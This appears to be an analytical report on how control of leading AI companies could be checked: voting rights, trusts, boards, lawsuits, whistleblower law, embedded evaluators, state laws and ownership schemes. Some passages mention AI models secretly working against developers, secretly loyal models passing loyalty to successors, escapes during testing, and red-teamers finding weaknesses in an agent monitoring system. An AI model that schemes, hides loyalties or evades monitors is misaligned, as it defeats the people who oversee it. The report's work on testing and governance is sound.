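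People who expect fast progress disagree about what governments would do. Aschenbrenner thought it would alarm officials into starting their own project, while several workshop participants thought it would leave officials too little time to do so. Both could be right if officials tried to take over but managed only to control a model's release. Slower progress would give governments more time to pass laws and rival laboratories more time to catch up.

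Whether the state intervenes also depends on money and politics. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, Washington invested $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research in 2025, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Congress would have to spend far more to compete directly with the laboratories, which helps explain why the workshop participants preferred a consortium that companies could pay for. They also said the presidential elections of 2028 and 2032 made forecasting harder.

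Segal sees the fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon as evidence that the United States has not settled the balance of power between AI companies and the state. In China, he argues, the Communist Party is clearly in command. Forecasts about American AI companies are therefore of little use for predicting who will control DeepSeek or Alibaba.

Forecasters also make different assumptions about whether legal control would survive a crisis. Whitehead's argument matters only if the people with the votes really make the decisions. OpenAI's directors could not enforce their decision to remove Sam Altman in 2023, and Musk's voting majority would not protect him from a government order like the one Anthropic received in June.

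Suppose criminals used an AI model to shut down hospitals in several cities. One workshop participant thought a sudden disaster could lead the government to nationalise a laboratory. Another thought officials would probably know enough about the companies' progress to avoid being surprised. If the government seized the laboratory, employees who disapproved might resign and leave officials with a model they could not safely run.

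## Which changes to company rules would limit those in control?

Investors, campaigners and law professors have proposed limiting the power of those who control AI companies by changing shareholder voting, boards, the rules on lawsuits and the treatment of whistleblowers. The main difficulty is that these changes often need approval from the people they would restrain.

| Proposal | Whom it would restrain | Who would have to adopt it |
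|---|---|---|
| One share, one vote, or a sunset clause | Founders with special votes | The founders, a stock exchange or Congress |
| Trustees chosen by outsiders | Anthropic's trustees and founders | The trustees and stockholders |
| Directors elected by staff | Executives and controlling shareholders | Whoever can amend the charter, or lawmakers |
| A safety committee with a veto | The chief executive and the rest of the board | The board, or whoever can amend the charter |
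| Separate nonprofit and company boards | OpenAI's directors | The OpenAI Foundation's directors |
| A wider right to sue over the public purpose | Directors of Anthropic and OpenAI | Delaware's legislature |
| Whistleblower protection | Managers who hide a danger | The companies or lawmakers |

### One share, one vote

Open MIC's *Investor Brief* (2026) came out on 20 May, the same day as SpaceX's prospectus. It argues that AI matters too much for a few "founder kings" to control it without answering to investors or the public. Its main evidence comes from social media companies, where it says shielding founders from investors led to real harm and persistently poor financial results. Open MIC wanted limits on founders' control written into company rules before more AI companies listed, because investors have the most leverage while a company is still asking for their money.

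The financial part of this argument is weak. Meta and Alphabet are among the most valuable companies in the world, and The Star's *Explainer-From Meta to SpaceX* (2026) cites a study in which American companies with several share classes outperformed the rest over five and ten years. The concern about harm does not depend on returns, because a founder could make shareholders rich with a product that harms other people.

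SpaceX's prospectus kept the rules that large pension investors had objected to. In *Letter to SpaceX re IPO*, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost (2026) wrote on behalf of public pension systems in New York and California with more than $1 trillion in assets. They asked for equal voting rights or an end to unequal ones after seven years, a mostly independent board, and a chairman other than Musk, Miami Herald reported. They relied on press reports of the planned rules, and Fortune found that every provision they criticised appeared in the prospectus a week later. The officials had little bargaining power because, according to capefearadvisors in *The Letter Before the S-1*, they acknowledged that they would own SpaceX whatever its governance.

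A stock exchange could require equal votes per share without the founders' consent. The New York Stock Exchange did so for about sixty years, but relaxed its rule in the 1980s when companies could list elsewhere. The SEC then tried to restrict unequal votes on every exchange, but in 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency lacked the authority. The remaining options are voluntary action by the exchanges, which still compete for listings, and a new law.

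### A seven-year sunset at SpaceX

A time-based sunset is a compromise that lets founders keep their extra votes for the first years after listing. The Council of Institutional Investors asked SpaceX to adopt one in *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), two days before the company priced its shares. Under the council's policy, every share would carry one vote within seven years of listing unless the holders of each class voted for an extension. Musk could not approve an extension alone, because he held only 12.3% of the Class A shares before the offering, according to investingLive (2026).

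For SpaceX, a seven-year period would end in June 2033. The table uses the share counts in SpaceX's amended prospectus and the 639 million shares it sold in June, including the extra shares described in its *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). It assumes nobody trades and SpaceX issues no more shares.

| Holder | Voting power after the listing | Voting power after the sunset |
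|---|---|---|
| Musk | 82.3% | 46.0% |
| Other holders of Class B | 7.4% | 3.6% |
| Buyers in the June offering | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| Other holders of Class A | 9.3% | 45.5% |

Most of the votes Musk lost would go to people who owned Class A shares before the listing, such as early investors and employees. By 2033 many of them will probably have sold to index funds and other public investors.

Under the sunset, Musk would lose his majority but probably keep his job. In a vote decided by the shares cast, his opponents would need more than 85% of all the other shares, and many shareholders never vote. If he could not vote the 1.3 billion shares he has yet to earn, he would have about 40% of the vote, and his opponents would need 67% of the rest. The sunset would matter more if he sold stock or SpaceX issued a lot of it. If SpaceX bought Cursor with new shares, his share of the vote would fall by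 about 1.5 percentage points, compared with half a point under the present rules.

A carelessly drafted sunset could also fail. Class B holders can elect 51% of SpaceX's directors as long as any Class B share exists. If a sunset cut each Class B share to one vote without converting it into Class A, Musk would still choose most of the board.

The council has petitioned Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange to require that special voting rights expire after seven years unless outside investors agree to extend them, and has drafted a federal bill to do the same. Its petitions cover only newly listed companies, so they would presumably not affect SpaceX, Meta, Alphabet or Anthropic. OpenAI is the only leading laboratory that has not yet listed, and its nonprofit Foundation holds the special votes. Unless the rule made an exception, outside investors could end the Foundation's power to appoint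 directors after seven years by refusing an extension.

An event-based sunset ends special votes when something happens to the founder, such as death, resignation or the sale of most of their stock. Anthropic's Class F share has one, which takes effect when too few founders remain. At SpaceX, a sunset triggered by Musk's departure would do little as long as only he could remove himself. A rule that founders must own at least 20% of the company would end Zuckerberg's special votes at once, because he owns about 13% of Meta. Musk could sell more than half his stock before the same rule affected him. Founders who accept such a clause can choose an event they expect to be far off.

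### Would investors be more careful?

Giving every share equal votes would make founders answer to investors, who may care less about safety than the founders do. If Anthropic applied this rule strictly, Amazon and Google would together have about 28% of the vote and the seven founders about 10%. Amazon and Google both sell rival models and earn money when Anthropic uses their clouds. The Long-Term Benefit Trust would lose its right to elect directors because it has no financial stake in the company.

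A narrower reform at Anthropic would cancel only the founders' Class F share and leave Amazon's and Google's shares without votes. The founders would then have about 22% of the general vote and employees up to about 40%, so employees would usually decide the outcome.

Supporters of equal votes can reply that nothing obliges a founder to be careful. Large pension funds also own shares in hospitals, insurers and many other businesses that a dangerous model could damage, so they bear some of the harm that a founder with one company can ignore. But the funds would need to know about the danger, and fund managers who are judged on each year's returns may not wait for the benefits of caution. Equal votes would let shareholders replace a cautious leader as well as a reckless one. The case for them is stronger at SpaceX, where nobody else can replace the leader, than at Anthropic, where the trust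 already chooses most of the board.

### Letting other people choose trustees and directors

Anthropic's trustees pick their own successors, which is one of Fried and Reiter's main objections. Outsiders could choose some of the trustees instead. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, a 2024 set of proposals by Nathan Schneider, Divya Siddarth and Joal Stein, suggests a council of experts and members of the public with rotating membership. The council could advise an AI company or hold a seat on its board. Anthropic could also let such a council name two of the five trustees.

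The council might know little about AI and rely on Anthropic's own briefings. If public officials appointed the trustees, they could choose people who would side with the government in a dispute like the one over military use of Claude. The new trustees would also have no more power over a release than the old ones.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* also points out that hardly anyone has a reason to sue trustees who do too little. The trust has a purpose but no beneficiaries who could sue. The company and its large stockholders can sue, but they would be unlikely to do so if lax trustees allowed a dangerous but profitable release. A charity or state official with the same right would be more likely to use it.

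The article also questions the trustees' one-year terms. Studies of foundation-owned businesses, which are more common in Europe, suggest that they do well when the foundation's directors think of themselves as owners. A trustee who may leave within a year has little time to develop that attitude. Longer terms would make it harder for trustees to drop a colleague, but would also protect bad trustees.

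Schneider and his colleagues would also give employees a formal say. German law gives staff representatives half the supervisory board seats at companies with more than 2,000 employees, although the chair, whom shareholders can choose, breaks ties. At Anthropic, the trust's three outside appointees would need a fourth vote to dismiss Dario Amodei, and a director elected by staff could provide it.

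Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, went further when it listed in 2021 and gave employees shares with ten votes each. *Shared Code* predicted that employees would gain control of the board over time. But votes attached to shares give the most power to the people with the most stock. *Shared Code* calls for the broadest possible range of workers to take part, including support staff, and one vote per person would achieve that better.

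The proposal acknowledges that employees may lack information and cannot be relied on to serve the public when a few of them stand to become very rich. Employees whose wealth depends on the share price might elect a director who wants the hospital-breaking model released on time.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers linking pay to safety, which could change that incentive. A researcher might receive 12,000 shares after three years if the laboratory met its safety goals, and 8,000 if it had a serious accident. At $83 a share, the difference would be $332,000. Someone independent would have to judge the results, because managers could set easy goals, and staff might hide an accident to protect their bonuses. Some dangers would also appear only after the three years.

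The article also discusses debt that turns into shares if a company abandons its mission. The conversion would shrink existing shareholders' stakes, which gives them a reason to defend the mission. The article says private laboratories probably could not find enough buyers willing to accept a low return for a good cause. Anthropic can now sell securities to the public, which makes the idea easier to try. But new shares would not reduce the votes of its Class F share, so the founders would lose money but keep control.

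### Committees with a veto and separate boards

Fan and Nguyen propose in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology that the law require AI startups to have a board committee on security and safety. OpenAI's Foundation already has a committee that can halt a release. Anthropic's committee has two members, one elected by the trust and one by shareholders. If Anthropic gave the committee a veto, the company would have to decide whether one member could use the veto alone. If both had to agree to a veto, the more permissive member could let every launch proceed.

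A board can usually create or abolish a committee by its own vote. A veto is therefore safer if it is written into the charter or into an agreement with an outside authority, as at OpenAI. At SpaceX, even a charter provision might not last, because Musk has enough votes to choose the directors and approve an amendment. A veto over releases also would not stop a model from escaping during testing.

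OpenAI's two boards would restrain each other more if fewer people sat on both. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors now do. Replacing four of them with outsiders would give the Foundation's board an independent majority of six. That board chooses its own members and could make this change without consulting investors.

California's attorney general could press for a more independent board. A July 2026 commentary in Fortune says his office confirmed it was still investigating OpenAI. The commentary also notes that no independent appraiser checked whether the Foundation received a fair price in the restructuring, so a court or regulator could still order the company to transfer more equity. OpenAI might accept a more independent board to help settle such a dispute.

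However, a separate board may know too little about the company it oversees. The *Amoral Drift* article suggests that OpenAI's old board was so removed from the company's daily work that it failed to foresee how staff and Microsoft would react when it fired Sam Altman. An independent Foundation board would need its own technical staff and regular contact with OpenAI's researchers, or it could repeat that mistake.

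### Suing over the public purpose

Only shareholders can sue the directors of Anthropic and OpenAI for neglecting the public purpose. At a private company they need a 2% stake, which is worth about $25 billion at OpenAI's November valuation. Only the Foundation, a large group of employees, or investors such as Microsoft and SoftBank could easily reach that. At Anthropic, $2 million of stock is enough. Its employees own about $44 million each on average, so many of them could sue alone, but they would be suing their own employer over a decision that might have made them richer.

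No shareholder seems to have won such a suit in any reported case. The *Amoral Drift* article found very little public litigation of this kind. Even the failed suit against the student lender MPower was about the price of its shares, not its public purpose.

Delaware's legislature could also let hospitals, charities or the state's attorney general sue. That would help only if legislators also raised the standard for directors, because otherwise a hospital would have to prove that no sensible person could have approved the release. Extending OpenAI's mission-only rule on safety questions to every public benefit corporation would give courts a firmer rule to enforce, but competitors might fund lawsuits to delay each other's products.

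Companies can also avoid a stricter law by changing their legal form or the state where they are incorporated. xAI was a public benefit corporation in Nevada for only about a year before it became an ordinary company (Gadinis 2026). SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

An article on LexBlog objects more broadly that even a tighter law would not protect a company from constant commercial pressure or government orders. In early 2026, Anthropic resisted the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI did not visibly do so, even though OpenAI had the more elaborate structure. The article attributes this difference to the conviction of Anthropic's leaders. One dispute is weak evidence, since the two companies may simply have disagreed about the terms. But the article also says that good structures can make a failure visible. Lawsuits can do that even when the shareholders lose, because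 they may force a company to hand over internal documents.

SpaceX has also made it harder for investors to sue by letting insiders sell shares early. Under the Securities Act, buyers can recover losses caused by a false statement in a prospectus without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. But they must show that their shares came from that offering, which becomes practically impossible once insiders' older shares mix with the new ones. A standard lock-up delays this by stopping insiders from selling for 180 days. SpaceX let some holders sell up to 20% of their shares soon after its second-quarter results, and more in stages from the seventieth day. The Council of Institutional Investors warned that this would shorten the period in which new buyers were protected. Anthropic allowed some employees to sell on the first day, so its investors may face the same problem. Companies and their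 banks could return to a single release date, but insiders would have to wait longer to sell.

### The right to warn

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, asked for a "right to warn" the public. They wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements not to criticise the company over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with directors, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish staff who published confidential information about a danger after other channels had failed.

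California has since made some of this law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who tell the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager about a catastrophic danger. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports and tell their directors about them at least once a quarter.

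If the model that could attack hospitals is due out in two weeks, a quarterly report might not reach the directors until after the launch. The act covers employees whose work is to assess or manage serious risks, so it would protect the tester but perhaps not an engineer on another team who saw the results. It does not protect someone who goes to a journalist or warns the hospitals. The danger must also be one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. For hacking, the act mainly covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so it might not protect a tester who feared that criminals would direct the model.

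Listing also protects staff, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids listed companies from punishing employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders, even if only to a supervisor. The act now covers staff at Anthropic and SpaceX but generally not at OpenAI. Employees of any company, listed or private, can take evidence of securities fraud to the SEC, which may pay them 10% to 30% of the penalties in a large case. These laws would help a tester whose managers had told investors that a dangerous model was safe, but not one whose company had disclosed the danger and released the model anyway.

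European whistleblower law is broader in one respect. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act, and it can protect people who go straight to the public about an imminent danger. But it mainly helps staff in Europe, and most of the leading laboratories' researchers are in the United States.

A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect AI workers across the United States, including contractors, who report concerns to managers, federal officials or Congress. As introduced, it does not cover reports to the press. Companies could not use employment agreements to remove the protection. A tester at SpaceX could then report a danger without breaking a contract, but because every director would owe their seat to Musk, the report would help only if an official had the power to act on it.

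## Which outside checks and new forms of ownership are proposed?

Independent evaluators have begun to inspect Anthropic and OpenAI from the inside, and California and New York have passed laws that make large developers disclose risks. Neither the inspections nor the laws let an outsider stop a release. Some proposals would change who owns the companies, by selling shares around the world or by giving the public a stake.

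### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside an AI lab, ideally with the same access as its staff. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

In October Anthropic brought in six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or details of how the models are built. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove a few narrow kinds of information. METR can object publicly to a removal without revealing what was removed.

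Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's permission to publish its review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report. Anthropic also plans a middle tier of evaluators who will see more and can publish without permission.

If METR's staff saw the hospital test results two weeks before the launch, they could question the testers, find out whether managers had overruled them, and publish a warning, but they could not delay the launch. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. But those inspectors work for agencies that can order a bank to change what it does, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

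Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, which avoids a conflict of interest but limits how many people they can send.

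### OpenAI's narrower version

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, the four organisations can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and model versions saved partway through training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Apollo will send six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. It will test four claims: that training did not encourage this behaviour, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it inside the company, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

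OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi explains that Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose a tester told Apollo that managers had ignored the hospital danger. If OpenAI refused to confirm this and Apollo found no other proof, Apollo's report could mention the refusal but not what the tester had said.

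OpenAI will also choose which employees Apollo can interview, and Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers OpenAI has approved. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that METR's assessment will be less extensive than METR had proposed. Thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

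Evaluators also need staff who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said his former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

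Even with willing staff and full access, evaluators would have a great deal to read. After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Longer visits should help, but evaluators may still depend on AI to read a laboratory's records.

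They have still found problems. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents and discovered several new weaknesses.

### The White House accord and state laws

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. It encourages them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", and the Associated Press reported that it also covers internal controls and a board committee. Breaking it carries no legal penalty, and the signatories can choose their own evaluators, so xAI could pick one much less independent than METR. The accord may still have had some effect, because OpenAI cited it when announcing its November agreements.

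Developers have to obey state laws even if they disagree with them. Anthropic backed transparency bills in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315), according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The main duties in the California and New York laws apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare notes that Amodei has defended this threshold as a way to spare smaller companies.

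| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | The Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
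| Who can sue | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million at first, then $3 million |

Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the fines alone would hardly deter it. Publicity might be a stronger deterrent. In California, a developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a summary of its risk assessment and say to what extent it used outside evaluators, though it does not have to use any. A company that disclosed the hospital danger accurately could still release the model.

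State officials can also use other laws. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

Amodei now thinks disclosure is too weak. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he complained that political institutions move far too slowly for a technology that went from writing little code to writing most of it at major AI companies in four years. He wants qualified outsiders to test every frontier model for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three dangers worse. A government agency could then block or withdraw a model, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground unsafe aircraft.

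Unlike the Commerce Department in June, such an agency could block the hospital-breaking model for Americans as well as foreigners, under published rules. It would need enough experts to judge the tests itself, and enough independence to resist the companies and a president who wanted to punish one of them.

### A second prospectus

State disclosure laws concentrate on catastrophes. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026), Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, proposes a broader document called a "Public Risk Statement". He observes that about 30% of Anthropic's prospectus deals with risks, but mostly risks to the company. The proposed statement would be a second document that covers the risks to everyone else.

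Chakravorti and the charity Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks that records who was harmed and what remedies exist. It includes people in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills declined through reliance on AI, and Kenyan workers who had to label disturbing content. Chakravorti found that Anthropic's prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. The statement he proposes would have to explain who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

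As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic already has to report periodically on how it serves its public purpose. Chakravorti says Anthropic's disclosures so far describe effort more than results. Anthropic could use a Public Risk Statement to tell hospitals about a danger that investors would never need to hear about, though it would have to warn the hospitals privately first to avoid helping attackers.

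The proposal's main weakness is enforcement. Companies take care with a prospectus partly because investors who lose money can sue over false statements in it. A hospital would have no similar right to sue over a Public Risk Statement unless lawmakers created one. Several of the examples also involve other organisations' systems, so someone would have to decide which harms Anthropic should answer for.

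### Stopping a small group from seizing power

Disclosure would do little against executives or officials who wanted to use AI to take over a government. Coups have usually needed willing soldiers and officials, and some failed because too many refused to take part. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove that need. A leader could replace reluctant people with obedient AI systems, or keep the most capable models for a small group.

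A developer could also train a model to be secretly loyal to one person. 80,000 Hours compares such a model to a spy who appears to do their job while serving someone else. The model could pass the same loyalty on to later models, including ones the army uses.

Davidson and his colleagues recommend several safeguards. Developers would train models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asked. They would set rules for how their own staff could use the most capable models, and keep logs of that use. Outside experts would check models for secret loyalties, and strong security would stop insiders from tampering with them. Several independent groups would have access to the best models, so that no single group could use them unopposed.

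If a chief executive asked the unreleased model that can break into hospital systems to get into election officials' computers, the model should refuse. For testing, laboratories also keep versions without safeguards, so the internal rules could require a second person to approve access to those. If the executive got around both the refusal and the approval rule, somebody else could find out by reading the logs, provided the executive could not delete them.

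These measures could fail if the executive had authority over everyone involved, including the people who train the model and read the logs. 80,000 Hours warns that people in authority might remove the safeguards once they became inconvenient. It still considers some measures practical, such as audits and better internal security. It also points out that most people in power have a reason to support them, because they could lose power to a rival.

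Training a model to refuse also requires someone to decide what counts as a coup. An army has to act quickly in an emergency, and officials may object if a company's software can reject an order they consider lawful. The Pentagon raised a similar objection to Anthropic's restrictions on Claude.

### Which checks bind a founder?

Musk has enough votes at SpaceX to choose the directors, who could end most of these checks.

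| Check | Who can enforce it | Could Musk end it at SpaceX? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators, so far as their contract allows | Yes, when the contract permits |
| White House accord | Nobody | Yes |
| Public Risk Statement, if voluntary | Nobody | Yes |
| Refusals, logs and rules on internal use | The company | Yes |
| State disclosure laws | State officials | No, but he could still release the model |
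| Mandatory testing, as Amodei proposes | A government agency | No |

The same checks would be harder to remove at the other two companies. Anthropic's trust elects a majority of the directors, who could insist on keeping METR. At OpenAI, the Foundation's safety committee could demand better logs, and Altman does not control enough votes to replace its members.

Lawmakers could make some of the voluntary checks binding. For example, they could require a company to send its logs to an outside evaluator whom the founder could not dismiss. The evaluator would need a regulator or court to act on what it found. That would not help if the government itself were planning a coup, which is one reason Davidson and his colleagues want several independent groups to have access to the best models.

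### Open Global Investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed spreading ownership as well as supervising the company. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes how one or more listed companies could develop AGI with shareholders from all over the world. In the version with a single American company, the plan works as follows:

1. A company that is developing AGI lists its shares, if it has not already done so.
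2. People, investment funds and governments around the world buy them. A limit, perhaps 20%, applies to any one country.
3. The company can issue several classes of share, with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, for example. It might reserve the stronger ones for founders, or for citizens of countries that accept common rules on AI.
4. The board meets more often than usual and has more resources for oversight. Charities that aim to benefit all of humanity also buy shares.
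5. The US government regulates the company and can stop unsafe products, but promises not to seize it or impose punitive taxes on it.
6. The company puts some of its data centres in other countries, which makes it harder for any government to seize.
7. Governments help the company stay ahead with subsidies, restrictions on competitors and permission to buy them.

The last step does not apply if several companies are developing AGI. Bostrom calls his model "basically the status quo" because investors can already buy shares in several AI developers. He wants to move closer to the full version and, above all, to avoid nationalisation.

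He mainly argues that people already understand and defend property rights, whereas a new international body would take years to set up and might not work. Rich and powerful shareholders would have a reason to resist a government takeover. Foreign governments could share in the profits and have some say, so they might feel less need to race towards AGI themselves.

Bostrom also argues that a state project would be less fair than it sounds. An American one would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. It might not be very democratic even for Americans, since Harry Truman did not learn about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, until he became president.

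Bostrom supports this argument with the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a state project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96 (1 minus the 4.2% of the world's population who are American). He estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92. By this measure, share ownership today is very unequal, but less so than ownership of a state project would be.

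A government could still break its promise not to seize the company. As one safeguard, Bostrom suggests data centres that shut down unless enough foreign governments regularly send them a coded message. If twelve countries held keys and the centres needed five messages to keep running, any eight countries could stop them by withholding their messages, but seven could not.

### What the 2026 listings sold

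SpaceX and Anthropic sold more shares to the public in 2026 than any companies before them, so they came closer to Bostrom's model in one respect. But buyers in SpaceX's June offering got about 4.9% of the company and only 1% of the votes, and Anthropic's founders also kept a majority of the votes.

This undermines the part of Bostrom's argument that concerns influence. His Gini comparison measures who owns shares, not who can vote them. If one person has a fraction v of the votes and the rest of the world holds the remainder with a Gini coefficient of g, the coefficient for votes is approximately:

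1 − (1 − v)(1 − g)

Musk has 82.3% of SpaceX's votes. If the remaining votes were distributed as unequally as shares are in Bostrom's lower estimate, which has a Gini coefficient of 0.90, the coefficient for all SpaceX votes would be about 0.98. Votes in SpaceX would then be more unequal than influence over Bostrom's imagined state project. At Anthropic, where seven founders hold 61% of the vote, the same calculation gives about 0.96, roughly the same as for the state project.

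Bostrom says votes should ideally be widely distributed too, but his model doesn't guarantee it. With 1,000 votes per share, a founder would need only about 0.1% of a company to outvote everyone else, compared with 9.1% with ten votes per share. He suggested special share classes partly because founders might otherwise refuse to list. The founders of SpaceX and Anthropic listed on terms that let them keep control.

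Broad ownership can serve his other aims without giving investors control. Millions of shareholders may resist a government takeover even if none of them can choose a director, and investors abroad can share in the profits. But a foreign government that bought shares would get little say, and its citizens could still lose access to the company's models, as foreigners did when the Commerce Department restricted Fable and Mythos in June. The government could sue Anthropic's directors over the company's public purpose, but it would be unlikely to win.

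Another objection to the plan is that it would unfairly protect enormous gains for founders and early investors, including people whom critics blame for making AI more dangerous. Most of the public could buy shares only after others had taken much of the gain. Anthropic would have to be worth about $44 trillion for a buyer at the offer price to match Amazon's fortyfold gain on some of its Anthropic notes.

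Supporters of the plan can reply that investors took a risk under the existing rules and that a government should not punish them afterwards. The government could still tax very large gains more heavily, as long as the rate stayed well short of confiscatory. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have little influence, but he thinks most realistic alternatives would give them even less. Governments and charities could also buy shares for people who cannot afford them.

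### A public stake without votes

OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, which could hold shares in AI companies and give everyone part of the profits, even people with no savings. Alaska has a similar fund that invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays residents an annual dividend.

Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion and pays out all of its $50 billion annual profit. It issues new non-voting shares to a public fund, which ends up with 10% of the company. The fund's stake is worth $100 billion and earns $5 billion a year. Each existing shareholder's economic stake shrinks by a tenth, but their voting power stays the same. The table compares this with a golden share and with nationalisation, assuming that about 340 million Americans split the public's portion equally.

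| | 10% non-voting stake | Golden share | Nationalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public's annual income | $5 billion | None | $50 billion |
| Dividend per American | About $15 | None | About $147 |
| Can officials block the hospital-breaking model? | No | Yes, if the terms cover releases | Yes |
| Founder's voting power | Unchanged | Unchanged, but subject to the veto | None |

The dividend would matter much more if AI transformed the economy. If annual profit reached $1 trillion, the same 10% stake would pay each American about $294 a year. Divided among everyone in the world, it would pay about $12 each. Larger dividends would also give voters a stronger reason to oppose a costly delay, even though they could not vote on it.

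Nationalisation would give the public all the profit and control, but the government would normally have to compensate shareholders, which could cost about $1 trillion in this example. Officials would then face the same temptation that the founders face now, with fewer outsiders able to stop them. A golden share, which would give the government a veto, costs little and can be limited to a few decisions, such as whether to release a dangerous model. But an official could use the veto to punish a company for its opinions, unless the terms limited when it applied and a court could review its use.

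Giving a public fund ordinary votes would make little difference where a founder has a large majority of the votes. If SpaceX issued enough one-vote shares to give the fund 10% of the company, Musk's voting power would fall only from 82.3% to about 80%.
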